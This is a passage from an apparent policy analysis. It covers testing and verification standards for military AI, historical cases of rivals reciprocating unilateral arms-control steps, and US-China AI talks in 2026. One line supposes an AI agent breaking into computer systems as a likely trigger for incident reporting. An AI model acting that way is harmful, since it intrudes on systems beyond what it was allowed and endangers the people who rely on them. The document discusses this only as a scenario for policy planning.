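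Whistleblowers are useful however small the computer is, because an engineer knows when her manager has ordered her to skip the rain trials. A law that protects her if she tells a parliamentary committee also signals that the government intends to comply, since a government that planned to cheat would be protecting the person most likely to expose it.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a way to make test scores believable. The developer and the auditor load the AI model, the test program and the test data into a sealed part of a processor, which keeps all of them confidential. The processor runs the test and cryptographically signs the result, which is then published in a public register. A rival could then be fairly sure that a particular model had achieved a particular score, without seeing the model. This would improve on a shared benchmark for which each state reports its own scores,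 but it would not show that a deployed vessel runs the tested model or that the test included conditions such as rain.

Connecting the test to the weapon would require verifying the weapon's onboard computer. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing an AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks and certifies what the chip does. In principle, a military could use such a chip to prove which limits a drone's makers had programmed into it. Petrie and colleagues call this use speculative, and they see no easy way to stop a military from swapping the chip for an ordinary one when a conflict starts. The technology as a whole could take several years to develop.

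A companion study, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), suggests that the guarantee would be stronger if the hardware enforced the limits as well as reporting them. It leaves open whether arms control commitments can be turned into rules a machine can check. A machine could probably check a ban on firing outside set coordinates but not a ban on alarming a patrol crew. Even where a rule can be checked, few navies would accept rival-approved hardware that could stop their guns from firing.

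Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often replace technical tools that do not exist yet. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests gaining experience with verification through export controls, for example by estimating a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a trusted server. That would help track chips, but a navy's rivals already know roughly where its vessel is and want to know how it will behave.

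The navy could take a modest step now by publishing a cryptographic hash of every software version it approves, settings included. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the software. It changes completely if anyone alters a single character, and it reveals practically nothing about the code. If the vessel later killed four sailors, a neutral laboratory could compare the software on board with the published hash. A match would show that the vessel was running an approved version and not a hidden wartime one, but it would not show that the navy had tested that version well. If the navy had designed its vessels to erase their memory before a rival could capture them, however, it might destroy the evidence supporting its account.

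## Whether rivals have reciprocated earlier unilateral measures

A navy can publish its testing standard, admit its accidents and pay for an independent test office without its rival changing anything in response. No past case shows how a rival would respond to a testing standard for military AI. But states have taken many unilateral steps since the 1950s to limit dangerous weapons or make them safer, and rivals' responses have varied widely. The Soviet Union matched one American step within eight days, but after another it signed a treaty that it secretly violated for nearly twenty years.

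### Osgood's proposal and how researchers tested it

From 1959 the American psychologist Charles Osgood promoted a plan called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told a disarmament group that the great powers already responded to each other's every move. He hoped that this habit, which drove the arms race, might also help reverse it.

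Under GRIT, a state announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule and invites its rival to respond in any way it likes. If the rival does nothing, the state takes several more steps, preferably in different fields. If the rival reciprocates, the state takes larger steps, and if the rival takes advantage, the state pulls back or retaliates. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, explains that each step must be small and reversible enough not to endanger the state taking it. The owner of the vessel in the strait could, for example, announce that from May its vessels will point their guns away from crewed boats. In June it could start broadcasting warnings at 1,000 metres, and in July it could invite the rival's officers to watch a trial.

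*Arms Control without Treaties?* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) compares GRIT with two other strategies. In tit-for-tat, a state takes one step without asking for anything and takes another only if the rival does something similar. In conditional reciprocity, it says at the start what it wants in return, for example by offering to turn its guns away if the rival's patrols stay 1,000 metres off.

Psychologists tested Osgood's plan in the laboratory, mostly with versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In one game, by Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick, players had missiles and could convert some into factories. Svenn Lindskold, who ran many of the later experiments, concluded in a 1978 review that people generally became more cooperative when an opponent announced conciliatory moves and then carried them out. But the players, mostly students, learned at once what their opponent had done, whereas a navy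 may never learn whether a rival has tested its software.

Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman analysed Cold War relations statistically and found GRIT much more effective than tit-for-tat, according to Bunn and Holloway. A single friendly act, without a request for a response, was apparently too weak to overcome the inertia of the rival's bureaucracy. As an invented example, if each step had an independent 20 percent chance of getting a response, a series of five would get at least one response 67 percent of the time. In practice, though, a government that has ignored four steps will probably ignore the fifth.

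Bunn and Holloway read the cases as favouring conditional reciprocity, which accounts for all but one of the successes between 1957 and 1972. The big exception came in December 1988, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, whatever NATO did. They judge that this produced more important long-term results than any other step they studied.

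Conditional offers may have succeeded partly because of how leaders chose them. Bunn and Holloway believe that secret talks came before every successful conditional offer made in the 1960s after the Cuban missile crisis, so leaders probably made offers they already expected the other side to accept. Conditions also make little sense for a testing standard, because a navy that said it would test its vessels only if its rival did the same would be threatening to endanger its own sailors.

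*U.S. Unilateral Arms Control Initiatives* (Rose, 1988) studies six American initiatives, some successful and some not. It examines how the two sides bargained, the military, political and economic drawbacks of reciprocating for the Soviet Union, and domestic and international events at the time. Its attention to the rival's drawbacks is useful because a government planning a unilateral step tends to think mostly about its own. Rose returned to the subject in *Single-Shot, Conditional Unilateral Arms Control Initiatives* (1992).

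One case in Rose's book is the American effort to limit anti-ballistic missile systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. According to Bunn and Holloway, President Lyndon Johnson proposed in 1967 to delay an American system while he sought talks, though he later supported building one. When the Soviet Union agreed to negotiate in 1968, American satellites showed that work had stopped at a new site near Moscow that was two-thirds complete. The United States therefore saw part of the Soviet response before the two countries signed a treaty in 1972.

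### Two pauses in nuclear testing

In March 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced a halt to nuclear tests and reserved the right to resume if other nuclear powers kept testing. The timing was convenient, since the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and the United States was about to start one. The United States completed its series and stopped at the end of October, provided the Soviet Union did not test either. The Soviet Union, which had resumed testing that autumn, stopped in early November.

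Each side could detect most tests in the atmosphere from far away, but a small underground explosion was hard to tell from an earthquake. Negotiators tried to turn the pause into a treaty and failed, largely because they could not agree on inspections. At the end of 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing, and in 1960 France exploded its first bomb. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, a day or two after announcing that it would. The United States followed two weeks later.

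Neither side had promised to continue the pause, so the Soviet tests were not strictly cheating, but Soviet scientists must have prepared for them in secret. During the pause, American scientists also secretly ran experiments that released less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT, and they did not count these as tests.

The sudden end of the testing pause in 1961 made later offers harder to believe. The former ambassador Jack Matlock recalled that when Gorbachev declared another halt to testing in 1985, many of Ronald Reagan's officials remembered 1961 and were determined "never to be taken in again". Gorbachev kept his halt going for 19 months while the United States carried out more than 20 tests, according to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute (Bidgood and Revill, 2026).

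The second case went much better. On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. According to the Belfer Center, Kennedy knew Osgood's book, and his speech, like GRIT, was meant to change how the two sides saw each other. The Soviet Union paused its tests, and Khrushchev, after long resistance, accepted a ban that left out underground tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, eight weeks after the speech.

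Both militaries gave up little under the treaty. They had completed large series of atmospheric tests in 1961 and 1962 and could keep testing underground, as they did for decades. Atmospheric tests also spread radioactive debris that other states could collect, so cheating would have been hard to hide. Neither superpower is known to have tested in the atmosphere again, although some underground explosions leaked debris across borders.

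More steps followed through private talks. Bunn and Holloway list frozen military budgets, cuts in the production of nuclear material, and the withdrawal of about 20,000 Soviet and 14,000 American troops from East and West Germany. This cooperation ended as mistrust grew after Khrushchev's removal in 1964 and the escalation of the Vietnam War in 1965.

### The renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He required nothing from the Soviet Union, though he hoped other states would follow.

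Nixon gave up little of military value when he renounced biological weapons. His science advisers had concluded that the weapons were slow, unreliable and unpredictable, and did not keep well in storage. The United States also kept its nuclear and chemical weapons. Bidgood and Revill note that in August 1970 American diplomats saw signs of a change in the Soviet position. A year later the two governments published identical drafts of a treaty, and they signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

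The United States tried hard to show that it had kept its word. It began destroying its stocks in 1971, let the press report on the process, published more about its research and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not acknowledge the programme until 1992.

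The treaty provided for no routine inspections, and a vaccine factory can look much like one that makes weapons. The Soviet military may also have thought the Americans were cheating. Bidgood and Revill cite an interview in which Sergei Rogov, the director of a Russian research institute, said the military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. Officers who suspected cheating could see their own secret programme as keeping up with the Americans, although the suspicion was also a convenient excuse for a programme they wanted anyway.

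The Soviet breach shows that a rival can publicly join a renunciation and secretly exploit it when nobody can check. It does not show that Nixon made a mistake, since the United States could still deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons and it stopped paying for weapons its advisers considered nearly useless.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe, partly because he feared that an officer or an allied soldier might use a weapon without permission. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech. American officials hoped that the Soviet Union would install similar ones, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill millions of Americans.

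Moscow announced no matching policy and made no commitment about locks, so it had none to violate. The Americans also could not look inside Soviet weapons. The Soviet Union eventually developed comparable locks, but it is hard to say how much the American disclosure contributed, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to prevent officers from using nuclear weapons without permission.

Jeffrey Ding, in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), argues that sharing safety technology with a rival depends on how complicated it is. A rival can use the general idea of a simple lock without seeing one. More advanced safeguards are part of the weapon's design, so experts from both states have to work together, which requires trust and may reveal secrets. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly concludes that earlier contact between experts can be critical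 to later cooperation.

According to Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, China came late to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety and was eager to learn. American and Chinese laboratories worked together on nuclear security in the 1990s, but the United States refused to share its weapon locks, partly because the details could reveal how American warheads worked. The cooperation then collapsed amid accusations of Chinese spying.

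After September 2001 the United States gave Pakistan training and equipment to guard its nuclear weapons but again withheld American locks. Some Pakistani officials would have been reluctant to accept the locks anyway, because they suspected that these might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons. A state can want its rival's weapons to be safer and still be unable to help much.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 and 1992

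When Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, American officials worried about who controlled the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make the American cuts depend on its response.

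Before Bush spoke on television, an American diplomat briefed Gorbachev and Bush telephoned him. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with a similar list, and his successor in Moscow, Boris Yeltsin, reaffirmed it in January 1992. Some Soviet officials doubted that the American offer was genuine, but the cuts suited a government that was running out of money. Bidgood and Revill cite a Soviet estimate that the cuts would save about 11 billion roubles. Moscow also wanted to bring its weapons home before other Soviet republics could seize them.

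These exchanges, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, included no inspections or baseline figures. Sokov and Potter explain in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that the two sides did not agree on what "central storage" meant. The Americans understood it as storage far from the missiles, ships and aircraft that could carry the warheads. The Russians meant any site run by the department in charge of nuclear weapons, including sites at naval bases.

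In 2004 Russia said it had cut its tactical weapons by 75 percent, which would have left about 5,000 if an unofficial estimate of almost 22,000 Soviet tactical weapons in 1991 is right. Six months later it said it was no longer bound by the initiatives, but it seems to have finished the promised cuts two or three years after that, and in 2018 it described the initiatives as still fully relevant. The US State Department concluded in 2020 that Russia was not keeping all its commitments, but outsiders cannot verify this without agreed figures or inspections.

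Sokov and Potter still consider the initiatives a success, because the two sides removed at least 25,000 tactical weapons, a deeper cut than any treaty has achieved. Gorbachev had proposed a treaty with inspections, but the United States was not ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon dissolved.

### The pledge on anti-satellite missile tests

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. The following April the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of surface-launched anti-satellite missiles. Other states can easily check whether it is keeping this pledge because radars and telescopes can detect the debris from a test.

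More than 30 other states made the same pledge, and in December 2022 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution supporting it. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Sarah Erickson reports that 54 companies in 17 countries also endorsed it. But Russia and China voted against the resolution and did not make the pledge. They objected that it did nothing to limit the development of anti-satellite weapons, and the United States had already shown in 1985 and 2008 that its missiles could destroy a satellite.

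Tong Zhao, writing in the same annex, suggests that Moscow and Beijing now oppose some sensible measures more strongly when Washington proposes them. He recommends letting less closely aligned states take the lead. This is plausible, but it leaves open how a rival would respond to a rule that a state adopts for its own forces without asking others to sign.

In an earlier anti-satellite pledge, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov promised in 1983 not to be the first to put such weapons in space. The Reagan administration went ahead with a test in 1985, but in 1986 Congress cut off money for further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. Bunn and Holloway record that Congress maintained some form of this restraint until 1995. A rival's legislature may therefore reciprocate after its leaders have refused.

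### Which conditions went with reciprocation

The table compares the six cases from the point of view of the state that had to decide whether to follow.

| Case | Response | Observable conduct | Low military cost to the rival | Rival's own interest | Improving relations | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | United States stopped after seven months; Soviet Union resumed in 1961 | Mostly | Yes, at first | Some | Briefly | No formal breach, but secret preparations |
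| Kennedy's test pause, 1963 | Soviet pause, and a treaty in eight weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None known in the atmosphere |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Treaty in 1972 | Hardly | Apparently not | Little | Yes | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Disclosure of weapon locks, 1962 | Similar locks, at an uncertain date | No | Yes | Strong | Not at first | No promise to break |
| Nuclear initiatives, 1991–92 | Similar cuts announced in eight days | Partly | Yes | Strong | Yes | Disputed |
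| Anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Russia and China refused | Yes | Fairly low | Some | No | No promise to break |

Whether a rival could observe a measure did not determine whether it reciprocated. The anti-satellite pledge was the easiest of the six to check, yet Russia and China refused to follow it. The Soviet Union could not observe the weapon locks but built its own. Visibility mattered more once both sides had made promises. Both superpowers stopped atmospheric nuclear tests, which could be detected, while the ban on biological weapons, which nobody could check, failed to stop a huge programme.

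Rivals seem more likely to reciprocate a measure when doing so means giving up little military capability, but this is not enough. Russia and China did not join the pledge, even though each had already destroyed a satellite with a missile and could have kept those missiles. Joining Gorbachev's 1985 halt to testing would have required a larger sacrifice from the United States, which was developing new nuclear weapons and a missile defence programme while the Soviet Union had largely finished modernising. Reagan did not join because he thought that stopping would leave his country behind. Bidgood and Revill suggest that unilateral steps are more likely to succeed when both sides are at a similar stage of modernisation.

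Relations were improving in each of the three cases that led to lasting public commitments. The 1958 moratorium began with some hope of a better relationship and collapsed during a crisis. But the steps themselves may have partly caused the improvement in relations, as Kennedy and Gorbachev intended. The way a leader announces a step can also affect the response. Gorbachev told Reagan about his 1985 halt one day before telling the world, and American officials took it for propaganda. Bush also announced his plan within hours of telling Gorbachev, but he discussed it with Gorbachev by telephone first, and the two already trusted each other.

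Self-interest best explains why the Soviet Union copied American locks on nuclear weapons, and probably also why it could do so without a thaw in relations. Soviet leaders did not have to announce anything, sign anything or appear to follow an American lead.

The rival took a comparable step in five of the table's six cases, or in four if a treaty it secretly broke does not count. These six selected cases cannot show how often rivals reciprocate. Historians remember them partly because most of them produced results. Between 1953 and 1961, Khrushchev cut his armed forces by more than two million men, and the Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda. Adding those cuts, Gorbachev's 1985 halt and Russia's 2019 moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles, which the United States did not join, lowers the proportion from five in six to five in nine. Adding more successes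 would raise it again. Some of the responses might also have happened without the first step. The Soviet Union, for example, had good reasons to bring its nuclear weapons home in 1991 whatever Bush did.

### Safety measures and renunciations

The cases include two kinds of unilateral step, which give a rival different incentives. A safety measure, such as a lock, makes a state's own weapons less likely to cause a disaster. A rival can copy it to get the same protection, and gains nothing by only pretending to adopt it. In a renunciation, a state gives up a weapon or a useful activity, and its rival may do better by keeping it.

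A safety measure is usually a move in a harmony game, while a renunciation can create a prisoner's dilemma. The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives included both. Moving warheads into guarded storage was a safety measure, and destroying them was a renunciation, though of weapons that neither side much needed any more. *Arms Controllers Against Arms Control* (Costlow, 2017) criticises advocates who hope that large American nuclear cuts would lead Russia or China to make similar ones. This criticism has some force against renunciations, but it applies much less to safety measures, which can benefit a state even if no rival follows.

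A testing standard for military AI mostly resembles the locks on nuclear weapons. A rival has its own reasons to want robot boats that do not shoot at random, it can adopt the standard without admitting where the idea came from, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has. If the Soviet response to the locks is a guide, the rival might improve its own testing years later without declaring it publicly.

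The comparison is weaker in other ways. Engineers could fit a lock once and leave it for years, but a navy has to test its software again after every major update. A rival that copies a testing standard in a calm year may drop the standard when it falls behind. Testing also improves a weapon's performance in battle, which a lock does not, so a state has more reason to hesitate before helping its rival test well.

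The locks also gave Soviet leaders more control over their own officers, a benefit that a testing standard may not offer. A thorough test may instead show that an expensive weapon does not work, which the officials responsible for it may prefer not to know. Rivals are therefore probably most likely to adopt the parts of a standard that, like a lock, strengthen central control. An authoritarian government may care little about how many trials a foreign navy runs, but it has obvious reasons to want a gun that nobody can fire without permission and a vessel that stops shooting when it loses contact with headquarters.

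The idea of a lock was also new in 1962, whereas the need for testing is already widely known. A rival with poor testing is more likely to lack skills that are hard to learn from a document, such as how to build a realistic simulation of a crisis. If Ding is right, the rival would have to learn them through close contact between experts, the kind of help the United States refused to give China with locks. RAND suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. Such talks would reveal fewer secrets but teach less about testing.

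Some rules in a testing standard are closer to renunciations because they give up a possible advantage. Examples are a promise never to fire first and a rule that keeps a new swarm out of service until it has passed 6,000 trials. A rival could announce the same rule and ignore it, and its software would be about as hard to inspect as a Soviet vaccine factory. Bidgood and Revill's finding about modernisation is also discouraging, because military AI is still developing quickly and neither side has reached a natural stopping point.

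A drafter can test each rule in the standard by asking whether the navy would still want it if the rival secretly ignored it. The gun lock and the crisis trials would probably pass, because they protect the navy's own crews and reduce its mistaken shots. A promise never to fire first might not pass, and the navy could offer that promise separately, on condition that the rival's vessels visibly do the same.

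## How other states have responded to published military AI standards

Suppose a state publishes its testing standard for uncrewed vessels in January, and a rival navy is testing its own uncrewed vessels by June. The rival may be following the first state's example, or it may have planned the trials years earlier.

Four tests help tell these apart. The rival's step has to come after the owner's and address roughly the same danger. The rival's government, or good evidence such as a leaked planning document, has to connect the two steps. The rival also has to change what its forces do, because a government can announce a rule and ignore it.

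The hardest part is often showing that a published standard caused a rival's response, because both states may be reacting to the same events. If a third country's drone boat had killed fishermen in a storm, for example, the rival might have started trials in rain even if the first state had published nothing.

### The Political Declaration

In February 2023 the US State Department issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding list of good practices. CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) called it a unilateral statement that built on existing Pentagon policies, including the directive on autonomous weapons. The article urged Washington to turn the declaration into a shared commitment, starting with its closest allies, and warned that the declaration could "easily die on the vine" without significant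 American effort.

Under the declaration, states should rigorously test the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI for well-defined uses, and do so throughout its life. If a system keeps learning in service, they should check that its critical safety features still work. Senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses, and operators should be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

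The declaration sets no failure rate, number of trials or duty to report results. A navy could endorse it and keep testing its vessels only in calm water and daylight. The broad wording makes it easy for many countries to agree, which CNAS considered a strength, but it also makes an endorsement weak evidence that a state tests well.

The State Department revised the text after talks with other governments, and 58 states had endorsed it by late 2024, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. China, Russia and India had not.

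States endorsed the American declaration at the invitation of the United States, but it is harder to tell whether endorsing it changed what those states did. Japan endorsed the declaration in 2023 and published its guideline on AI in defence equipment in 2025. The endorsement may have influenced the guideline, but Japan had other reasons to write one. India launched its own framework for evaluating military AI in 2024 without endorsing the declaration.

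Signatories could have produced better evidence by sharing their results. Just before their first meeting in March 2024, *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) proposed exchanging the results of model evaluations and of red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. It also argued that a state that blames an accident on a weakness in its model is more likely to be believed if it has already disclosed that weakness. Sharing results is sensible among allies, but the rival in the strait would probably not be a signatory, so it would not see them.

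The declaration has no expiry date, and Washington is not known to have withdrawn from it. But the United States has since become less willing to sign similar texts.

### Three summits, and fewer signatures

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023. Each summit has produced a non-binding document.

| Summit | States endorsing its document | United States | China |
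|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

At the summit in The Hague, China endorsed the hosts' call to action but not the declaration that the US State Department presented there. This suggests that Beijing cares who sponsors a text, although the American text was also more specific, which may explain the choice.

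Russia has been less involved in the process. The Dutch hosts did not invite it to the first summit, held a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In December 2024 Russia and North Korea were the only states to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain.

At the A Coruña summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. This description fits bans on useful weapons better than rules on testing. The summits put both in one document, which may have made the testing rules harder to accept.

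### Human control of nuclear weapons

The clearest case of a rival moving towards a Western statement is China's agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to say the same. That November, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the American account quoted by Lonergan. The Chinese account included the same point.

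China's step came after the Western one, and the public American request makes a connection likely. But the 2022 wording covers the actions that inform a decision, which would include much of a warning system's work, while the 2024 wording covers only the decision itself. If Xi ordered a launch after software estimated a 94 percent chance of an American attack, a human would still have made the decision, as the 2024 wording requires.

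There is also no sign that China changed how it controls its weapons. Its leaders probably never intended to let software launch a missile, so they gave up little by making the statement. It was still useful because American planners had never had that assurance from Xi himself.

In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China urged major countries to develop the technology in a "prudent and responsible manner". The 2024 statement used the same phrase about military AI in general, so Chinese officials could reasonably say that Washington had adopted their wording.

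China had declined to endorse the Seoul document two months earlier, although it also called for human control of nuclear weapons. China may have objected to the Seoul wording, which was as broad as that of the 2022 statement, or to something else in the document. It may also have preferred to make the concession directly to the United States, from which it could expect something in return.

Russia made no matching statement in 2024. In late 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian leaders issued a joint statement. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists nuclear risk reduction among the statement's subjects, but not AI.

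### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Washington proposed this when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to the White House. The teams discussed AI during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

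The two governments gave compatible accounts of the outcome, but the American one reads like a list of new institutions and the Chinese one like a statement of principle. In the passages Lonergan quotes, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI, a channel for SI incidents, and a further exchange by November. The Chinese government said that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and that AI must stay under human control.

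In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the US-China AI dialogue would include testing. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) and *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, Russian state media, 2026) both reported the speech. Sputnik quotes him as expecting to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

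If that exchange happens, it will be the closest the two governments have come to comparing testing standards. But it is led by people who run economic policy, and it concerns advanced models before release. A general's decision-support system might run on such a model, so better testing could make its advice safer. Such testing would do little for the safety of the vessel in the strait, which depends on cameras, a gun lock and a radio link that model laboratories don't test.

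It is unclear whether the planned November meeting took place. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reported that on 8 October the Chinese foreign ministry declined to give a date and referred a reporter to the department in charge. The Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* later reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, still described the meeting as due that month. Abiri suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

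The incident channel also needs a definition of an incident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country was one likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Neither example involves a weapon, so if the vessel killed four sailors, its owner might first have to argue about whether a channel for superintelligence incidents covers a badly tested gun.

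Separate military talks are better suited to such an accident. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the September agreement also called for faster work on military crisis communications. The Korea Times reports that defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications. Another group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters between the two militaries. The two sides are also negotiating a memorandum on accident prevention, but progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree about it. A clause in that memorandum on how uncrewed vessels should behave near crewed ones would probably do more to prevent accidents in the strait than a general dialogue on AI.

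### The Shenzhen understanding

President Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent described an understanding on military AI in a television interview the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", but he also gave a considerably different version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

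The first version would require a person to take part in the vessel's decision to fire. The second would require only that an admiral order the patrol, and the vessel could then choose its own targets. A single shot at a patrol boat would hardly be a major operation anyway. The second version is more likely to reflect American policy, since the Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve each attack.

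The Chinese account is more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military operations. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) noted on 20 November that the White House had not yet released an account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported the following week that the understanding did not appear in any written statement from the talks.

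Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, because China said in 2021 that humans should be able to stop AI weapons at any time. But the understanding is hard to use because it is unwritten and only an American official has described it publicly. A Chinese admiral cannot order his staff to follow that official's statement, and quoting it to Beijing would have little effect.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice or how anyone would monitor compliance. Compliance would be hard to verify even if the text were clear, because an operation that a general approved after an hour's thought looks the same from outside as one he approved by pressing a button when the software prompted him. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits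 on which decisions must remain with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

### No standard, or no published standard

China and Russia have not published anything as detailed as the American directive on autonomous weapons, though their engineers may still work under rules.

China's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, issued regulations on testing military equipment that took effect in February 2022. State media published a summary but not the full text. According to the summary, new equipment has to pass performance tests and then operational tests before it enters service, and the military continues to assess it afterwards. The summary also says the regulations take account of the trend towards "intelligent" equipment, the usual Chinese term for equipment that uses AI. It does not specify how many trials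 an uncrewed boat needs, or whether those trials include tense encounters with a crewed vessel in poor light.

The regulations came a year before the Political Declaration, so they cannot be a response to it. They came ten years after the first American directive, but the summary presents them as part of a reorganisation of the Chinese military and does not mention the United States.

In 2022 Russia's defence ministry approved a concept for weapons that use AI, which it later described in UN talks. Russian papers for those talks list comprehensive testing at every stage, including in near-real conditions, among the ways to reduce the risk of failure. Russia uses this to argue against new international rules, saying that states can manage the risk themselves. Russian military equipment has had to pass state trials since Soviet times, mostly under standards that outsiders cannot read.

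A government's silence about military AI standards is weaker evidence that it has none if it rarely publishes its military rules. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a rival has a serious internal standard, and that a rival without one would publish nothing. If a rival with such a standard would publish it 80 percent of the time, silence should lower the analyst's estimate to 23 percent. If it would publish only 10 percent of the time, because it keeps nearly all its military rules secret, the estimate should fall only to 57 percent.

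Articles that military researchers write for each other provide better evidence. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI and warfare. Many of the researchers worried that China lacked good military data and reliable communications, and some doubted that its AI systems would be trustworthy or that it could test them properly. They may have exaggerated these problems to win funding, but they were writing in Chinese, so they probably weren't writing for an American audience.

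Russian researchers have openly described failures in at least one system. In 2018 Russia tested the Uran-9, a remotely controlled armed ground vehicle, in Syria. A defence ministry researcher later told a conference that operators had lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The vehicle had little to do with modern AI, but a lost link is one of the failures most likely to alarm a rival. The makers said they had fixed most of the problems, and Russia adopted the vehicle the following year. The case shows that Russian officials look for faults, but not that they wait for proof that the faults are gone.

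The table applies the four tests to the main responses.

| Response | Came after an American step | Similar content | Evidence of a connection | Known change in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsements of the Political Declaration, 2023–24 | Yes | Yes | Strong | Unclear |
| US-China statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Yes | Partly | Fairly strong | None |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Yes | Partly | Strong, since Washington proposed them | Talks, but no known change in testing |
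| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Yes | Human control, not testing | One American official's account | None |
| Chinese equipment-testing regulations, 2022 | After the 2012 directive only | Partly | None | Probably some |
| Russian concept for AI weapons, 2022 | After the 2012 directive only | Partly | None | Unclear |

No response in the table clearly passes all four tests. Statements and meetings have the best evidence of a connection to American policy. The Chinese regulations are the most likely to have changed how a rival tests its weapons, but no evidence connects them to an American example.

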